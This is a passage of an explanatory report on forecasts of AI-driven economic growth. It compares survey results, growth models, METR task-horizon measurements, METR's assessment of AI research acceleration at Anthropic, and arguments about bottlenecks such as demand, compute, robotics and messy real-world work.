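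Opinions differed sharply on what AI will be able to do and how useful that will be. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, and 49 percent thought it would cut the time at least in half. If someone expects very capable AI but no time savings, the formula gives almost no productivity gain, however early the AI arrives.

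### Full automation in five years or in 20

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes the date of AGI in a growth model. In the model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them. For this case, the paper compares a transition that takes 20 years with one that takes five. Wages can rise while enough tasks still need people, but they collapse when automation is complete. If there is no limit, people may always have work and wages can keep rising.

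The date of AGI determines when fast growth starts. However long automation takes, growth after full automation depends on how much people save and how much machines cost, as in the simple model in which machines replace workers perfectly.

In a simplified example, the economy grows by 2 percent a year until full automation and by 18 percent afterwards, the rate that Cunningham's comparison of forecasts lists for Korinek and Suh. If full automation takes five years, output in year 20 is 13 times today's. If it takes 20 years, output by then is only 1.5 times today's. Growth is the same in both cases from then on, so output stays about nine times as high with the earlier date. Agreeing on the date would remove this difference between forecasts, but it would not show whether 18 percent was the right growth rate.

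Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) calculates the date of full automation instead of assuming it. Users choose how much computing it would take to train AI that can do every task, and the model estimates how much investors would spend on chips and research to get there. More spending brings automation sooner, automation raises output, and the extra output funds more spending, so the model determines the date and the growth rate together.

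The 30 percent growth in Cunningham's comparison comes from GATE. That figure calls for caution partly because investors in the model foresee the returns from AI. Real investors have to guess, so they may spend less and automation may take longer.

GATE also shows a problem with forecasting the date of AGI separately from the growth that follows. AGI could arrive early because software becomes much more efficient, which would also make AI workers cheaper to run. Full automation leads to explosive growth only if AI labour is cheap, so a person who becomes convinced that AGI is near may have good reason to raise their estimate of growth after AGI as well. But if AGI arrives early because companies spend enormous sums on computing, the first systems might be expensive to run, and the early date would be weaker evidence of fast growth.

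### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute worked with economists on a survey designed to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. Karger and colleagues ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 staff of AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of invited experts completed it. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location between those who took part and those invited.

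Participants estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario is therefore at least close to AGI, and also includes capable robots. It describes what AI can do, so participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

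Economists on average gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent. The next table shows their median growth forecasts for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 | 80 percent range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
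| AI company and policy staff | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Karger and colleagues also asked about average growth from 2025 to 2029, which economists expected to be 3.3 percent with rapid AI progress. But the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the AI might not exist until after this period. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test, because firms would have had nearly 20 years to put the AI to use.

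In their written explanations, economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, trade conflict, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Karger and colleagues calculate that growth of 3.5 percent would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent. This is a small gain for AI that surpasses people at most tasks, even if bottlenecks hold output back. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, an economy could get a similar gain by making about an additional 15 percent of today's work free, if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. An economist who expects only 3.5 percent growth must therefore also expect very slow automation, expensive machines, some other large drag on growth, or stronger bottlenecks than this elasticity implies.

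The economists' median forecast was that, if progress was rapid, generative AI would assist 62 percent of work hours in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. Much of their caution about growth must therefore come from doubt about how much output that use would add.

### Does disagreement about AI explain disagreement about growth?

Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in economists' forecasts came from beliefs about AI progress. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, combined the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts.

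| Source of variance in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given AI progress | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given AI progress | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for less than a fifth of the total variance, and about 98 percent of that disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress. On these figures, almost all of the economists' disagreement about growth would remain even if they agreed on how capable AI would be in 2030.

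This seems to contradict Cunningham's view that the dispute is mainly about the pace of AI progress, but disagreement about pace can't change growth forecasts much among people who expect even very capable AI to have a small effect. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, going from 6.7 to 20 percent raises an economist's forecast by only 0.13 points. If it adds 27 points, as someone who expects explosive growth might think, the same change raises the forecast by 3.6 points.

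Cunningham compared published estimates from economists and AI insiders, some of whom assume full automation. Karger and colleagues analysed a sample in which few people expected growth above 10 percent. Both could be right about the people they studied.

The survey may also understate how much beliefs about AI affect growth forecasts. The rapid scenario combines cognitive work with robotics, so two economists could give it the same probability while imagining different machines. The survey would then count some of their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most participants who departed from the description did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts toward them.

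When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly to forecast growth from 2025 to 2029, the median answer was 2.4 percent. Anthropic surveyed the public's beliefs about AI, and its model translated them into growth of 5.3 percent in the year to January 2030. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the periods differ and Anthropic's survey came more than five months later. Still, the difference suggests that many people expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect, or that Anthropic's model turns their beliefs into more growth than they would.

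Other surveys are further evidence that dates and growth forecasts can vary separately. A panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' participants did, but made similar economic forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a spring 2026 survey on when AI would succeed at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In the earlier economic survey, superforecasters, experts and the public had all forecast growth of 2.4 to 2.5 percent up to 2030.

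In October 2026, EconoTimes reported a newer finding from the institute, that about 80 percent of each group it surveyed thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. This is weak evidence about growth because the survey did not ask about GDP, and the article does not name the groups or give the exact question. The finding is consistent with the earlier results if people expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 without changing everyday life much.

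### What an agreed date would settle

Anthropic's model gives one estimate of how much agreeing on a date for AGI would narrow growth forecasts. If everyone accepted the extreme scenario's value of 0.5 for the share of tasks within AI's reach, the spread between the modest and extreme scenarios would shrink from 20-fold to eightfold. If they also accepted its gain per task, because better AI usually saves more time, the spread would shrink to threefold. The remaining difference would come from how much people use AI. These results depend on the ranges that Korinek and colleagues chose, but they suggest that agreement about AI's abilities in 2030 would remove much of the disagreement about growth by then.

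Over a longer period, the effect of agreeing on a date for AGI depends on the date. The table shows average growth over the next 15 years if the economy grows by 2 percent a year before AGI and at a faster, constant rate afterwards. The faster rates come from the surveyed economists (3.5 percent), the AI company and policy staff (5.3), Korinek and Suh (18) and Aschenbrenner (30).

| Growth after AGI | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 15 years or later |
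|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 5.3% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 18% | 12.4% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 19.9% | 10.6% | 2.0% |

Suppose a sceptic expects AGI in ten years and growth of 3.5 percent a year afterwards, while an optimist expects AGI in five years and growth of 30 percent. They forecast average annual growth of 2.5 and 19.9 percent over the next 15 years, a gap of 17.4 points. The gap only narrows to 16.9 points if the sceptic accepts the optimist's date, but it falls to 8.1 points if the optimist accepts the sceptic's. If both expect AGI to be at least 15 years away, the gap for this period disappears, although they still disagree about later growth.

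The example assumes that growth rises only once AGI arrives, but in practice partial automation would raise it earlier. Forecasters also disagree about how large that earlier effect would be. The MIT Stone Center attributes the almost tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's to their different inputs. Neither estimate assumes AGI, so knowing when AGI will arrive would not close the gap.

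## What evidence supports short timelines?

Explosive growth in the next decade or so would require AGI to arrive soon. The evidence that it will comes mainly from tests of AI on software tasks and from AI companies' records of their own research. Because nearly all of this evidence concerns coding and AI research, it is most useful for judging when AI could take over AI research, and less useful for judging when it could do the work of lawyers, managers or nurses.

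### Measuring AI by the length of the task

The best-known measurement is the time horizon, produced by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software checks the results.

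METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. A simple way to write it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance of success. If k is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of h, and the 99 percent horizon is about a hundredth of h. An AI with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of ten hours, and would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

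The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The next table combines METR estimates listed by the newsletter Understanding AI with a more recent one from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

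| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. Recent models have improved faster, and Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizon grows about tenfold a year at the new rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the old one.

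Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. A work year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.6 times to reach it. The table shows when the horizon would reach a work year and two other lengths.

| 50 percent horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
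| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | early 2029 | early 2031 |

If k is 1, reaching 80 percent reliability takes two more doublings, which adds about seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one.

### Problems with the time horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, but most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that a newcomer lacks. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee who knows the project would need less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed widely. AI also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

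The choice of tasks could exaggerate progress. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more would raise the horizon considerably. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, skills that OpenAI has said it targets when training its coding models. By January 2026, METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR (2026) acknowledged that the new suite had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

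In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR had to estimate how long people would need for these tasks, so the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain than the earlier ones. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a wide range, from 5 to 66 hours.

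The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months this would move a forecast by only a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

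Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looks. But the time horizon has grown about 60-fold since o1, almost entirely in the range where longer tasks are harder, so this criticism doesn't undermine the recent trend.

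Nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has forecast coding automation from METR's trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change brought the date forward by about six months. By August, he and his colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation. Besides completing longer coding tasks, a company has to decide which tasks are worth doing.

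The November update tested such judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's trend is good evidence that AI will soon do very long, well-specified software projects, but forecasters need other evidence to conclude that it will be able to run a research programme.

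### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies can measure the pace of their own research, but they control what outsiders see. Between August and October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

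METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because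 the index understates Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The case for short timelines also depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that public models alone are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

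METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are not public. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

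METR's estimate is better evidence than a company's statement about itself, because METR saw the internal data and could publish its overall conclusion freely. But other researchers can't check the central judgement, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The assessment also showed how much a company's wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in its private report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the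 company's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they account for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

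Finding better algorithms requires both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally (an exponent of 0.5 for labour) and only labour speeds up, researchers must work nine times as fast to improve algorithms three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra allows for this and arrives at roughly a tenfold speed-up, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7, researchers would need to work only about 4.8 times as fast to triple the rate of improvement.

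Anthropic staff informally report that the company's internal models speed up their work by a factor of about 12. This is strikingly close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is not very strong evidence because people judge their own productivity badly. In a survey covered by METR (2026), participants thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

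Code output is easier to count than research progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several economic models and found that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Researchers might also use much of the extra code for experiments that would not have been worth writing by hand.

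### Who leads the research?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is self-reported and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a model that overrates its contribution would inflate it.

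Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published figures would pass 50 percent in February 2027 and reach 100 percent a year later. But six months of data are weak evidence for either date. The line also assumes that the last quarter of the work is no harder to automate than the first, whereas weak links are usually among the last tasks to be automated.

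Choosing good experiments, a skill researchers call research taste, is a harder test for AI. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent did all the programming, so better coding could not decide the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies they had been well behind those experts less than a year earlier.

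*TasteVal* matters because a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt a software explosion. A model that learns twice as much from each experiment partly makes up for that shortage. But the tasks came with a goal and a way to measure success, and a research leader often has to supply both. METR's finding that models could not design useful AI tests suggests that choosing experiments for a given problem is easier than choosing the problem.

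Evidence from OpenAI also supports short timelines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that agents rarely did high-level planning.

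OpenAI's figures also show how much help the agents need. The Rundown AI reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes from its success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

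### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines such evidence in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding, and how much each stage of automation then speeds up further research. It has three main milestones:

- An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
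- A superhuman AI researcher, also the central milestone of *AI 2027*, can replace a company's human researchers, which takes research taste as well as coding.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard than AGI as defined here.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. The team prefers the coding speed-up method. In a simple version of it, Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast. He expected the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, to double every five months, and thought a speed-up of 20 would amount to an automated coder. The gain would have to grow from 1 to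 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The forecast date for an automated coder depends heavily on the assumed current speed-up. Kokotajlo's lower limit was 1.04, from a METR experiment that METR itself thought gave too low a figure. Starting there would move the date to 2030. If the gain instead doubled every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date would be late 2027.

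The three forecasters also used the full model and their own judgement. In their August forecasts, they agreed more about the earliest plausible date for an automated coder than about the latest.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
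| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters shortened their timelines because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive during 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

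They checked the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the estimated pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | late 2027 |
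| Staff-reported speed-up, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

These methods rely heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. If METR's estimate is too high or Anthropic's staff exaggerate, several rows will be wrong in the same direction. The AI Futures Project also published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and it warned that its modeling might contain errors.

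### Why the August model missed the acceleration

Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. In Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent. The team considered whether wrong parameter values or flaws in the model's structure explained the discrepancy, but reached no firm conclusion.

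The August inputs explain part of the miss. If AI made coding twice as fast in August and the gain doubled every five months, coding would be about 2.5 times as fast by November. If all other research work sped up as much, overall progress by Cotra's method would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before, even before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. An overall pace of 1.7 requires researchers to work four to six times as fast. So either AI was helping researchers far more than Kokotajlo's team believed, or METR's estimate is too high.

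The second possibility deserves some weight. If the true acceleration is the factor of 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.3. This is close to what the August inputs imply and within METR's range.

Others shared the surprise of Kokotajlo's team. Earlier in 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had concluded that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because people inside AI companies had been describing such an acceleration for months.

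### Messy work

The most detailed recent case for longer timelines is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026). Naam argues that forecasters have relied on clean benchmark tasks because they had no data from real work, and that they should change their minds now that OpenAI and Google have published some. By his figures, AI is 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long.

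Naam discusses three replies. The index he uses to estimate METR horizons may be unsuitable, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could distort the comparison badly, because if a fifth of researchers' requests were impossible, even a perfect AI could not complete more than 80 percent of them.

OpenAI's other results suggest that something like this is happening. Its agents complete almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but they reach 80 percent success only on tasks about 15 times shorter. If k were 1, those tasks would be only about four times shorter. Success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, which means that many failures have causes other than length, such as vague instructions or missing context. Those failures matter to anyone who wants to replace employees, but task length measures them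 poorly.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay automation without preventing it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about 18 months at the recent rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If that continued, automation of real work could lag behind benchmarks by many years. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish whether the gap is widening, but future reports from OpenAI and Google should settle the question.

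### Missing abilities

Other sceptics think today's AI lacks abilities that more of the same training may not provide. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reports that, as of April, AI failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects, still made up facts, and struggled with long-term planning and with abstract reasoning that people find easy. Newsroom America explains why such gaps might last. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

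The usual reply is that weak abilities can improve very quickly. MIT FutureTech cites METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. A 95 percent failure rate can therefore come just before rapid improvement. *TasteVal* also shows AI overtaking experts at part of a job that many people considered a matter of judgement. Sceptics can answer that *TasteVal* also scored its results, so it doesn't show that AI can learn where no good score exists. More tests like METR's would be better evidence than either argument. The case for a lasting gap would weaken considerably if models began to design AI tests that METR's staff wanted to use.

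### Robots

People who expect a long wait for general-purpose robots argue that robots must handle rare situations that appear only after long use in real places. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a system that folded clothes successfully 778 times across nine types of garment, a success rate of 99.1 percent. Its developers acknowledge that it must still handle difficult edge cases before it is ready for commercial use. At that rate, a robot that folds 500 garments a day would fail four or five times a day, and mistakes with electrical wiring or a patient would do more harm than mistakes with clothes.

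But the same developers also found that with a stronger general model, each new piece of training data improved the robot's performance more in places it had not seen. Their robot could learn some behaviours from one demonstration and learned efficiently from recovering after mistakes. If this holds for other jobs, robots may need much less real-world practice than self-driving cars did.

Slow progress in robotics would delay the full automation that forecasts of explosive growth depend on, but it would not delay AGI, which covers only cognitive work. Evidence about AI researchers can't resolve doubts about the pace of robotics.

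### Computing power and data

The remaining argument is that AI research will run short of computing power or data before it can automate itself. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, which would be almost $6 million over a working year. Chips that run agents are not available for experiments or training. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August while its compute supply was also growing, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

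Those who expect short timelines reply that the acceleration is already happening despite these limits. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it was. A year is also a short period. Cotra notes that just maintaining the faster pace requires AI to speed up researchers by more and more, because ideas get harder to find while the human workforce and compute grow at their old rates.

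A shortage of training data could also slow progress. AI-generated data that software can check may be enough to automate much of AI research, but it would help less with work whose results take years to judge. The shortage could therefore delay AGI even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived on time. Automated researchers might find ways for AI to learn from less data, as people do, but no current measurement shows how long that would take.

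## How quickly does capable AI show up in output?

Some economists accept that AI is improving very fast but still expect it to raise growth slowly. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities has begun. They accept that growth theory permits an economic explosion, but they expect long delays between an invention and its effect on GDP. Their baseline is 4 to 5 percent growth over the next 10 to 15 years. They do not call it a forecast, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

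Their baseline is still above the 3.5 percent that economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected if AI progress was rapid. US output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s and then slowed again, according to Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026).

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

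Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

GDP growth is an average of industries' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each industry. Suppose highly automated industries receive 30 percent of spending and grow by 50 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. GDP then grows by about 16 percent a year at first. But the automated products become cheap, and if other goods are poor substitutes for them (an elasticity of 0.5), their share of spending falls to about 4 percent within six years. GDP growth is then just under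 4 percent, even though the automated industries are still growing by 50 percent a year.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* also points out that computing has followed this pattern. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs, services that people value for the human relationship, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. How much this slows growth depends on how many of these remain. If AI and robots could produce nearly everything, people would have little else to spend money on.

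Demand could also fall short. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, and AI developers might earn too little to keep innovating. This is a better argument against a growth explosion starting than against one continuing. If consumption fell from 80 to 65 percent of output, consumers would at first buy 19 percent less, but if the economy grew 30 percent a year, they would be buying more than before within a year.

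Workers might not have the income to buy the extra output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Workers as a group then earn about the same as they would without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Growth can continue if they spend the money or invest it in more production, but it will slow if they expect no customers for what new factories would make.

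Cyber damage would have to be large and keep rising to prevent double-digit growth by itself. An attack that destroyed 2 percent of a year's output would lower growth by about two percentage points that year, and output would then recover. To cut growth from 10 percent to 5 percent, the share of output lost to attacks would have to rise by roughly 5 percentage points every year. Fear of attacks could slow growth more than the damage itself. A bank that won't give AI agents access to its payment system can't automate much of its work, however capable the agents are.

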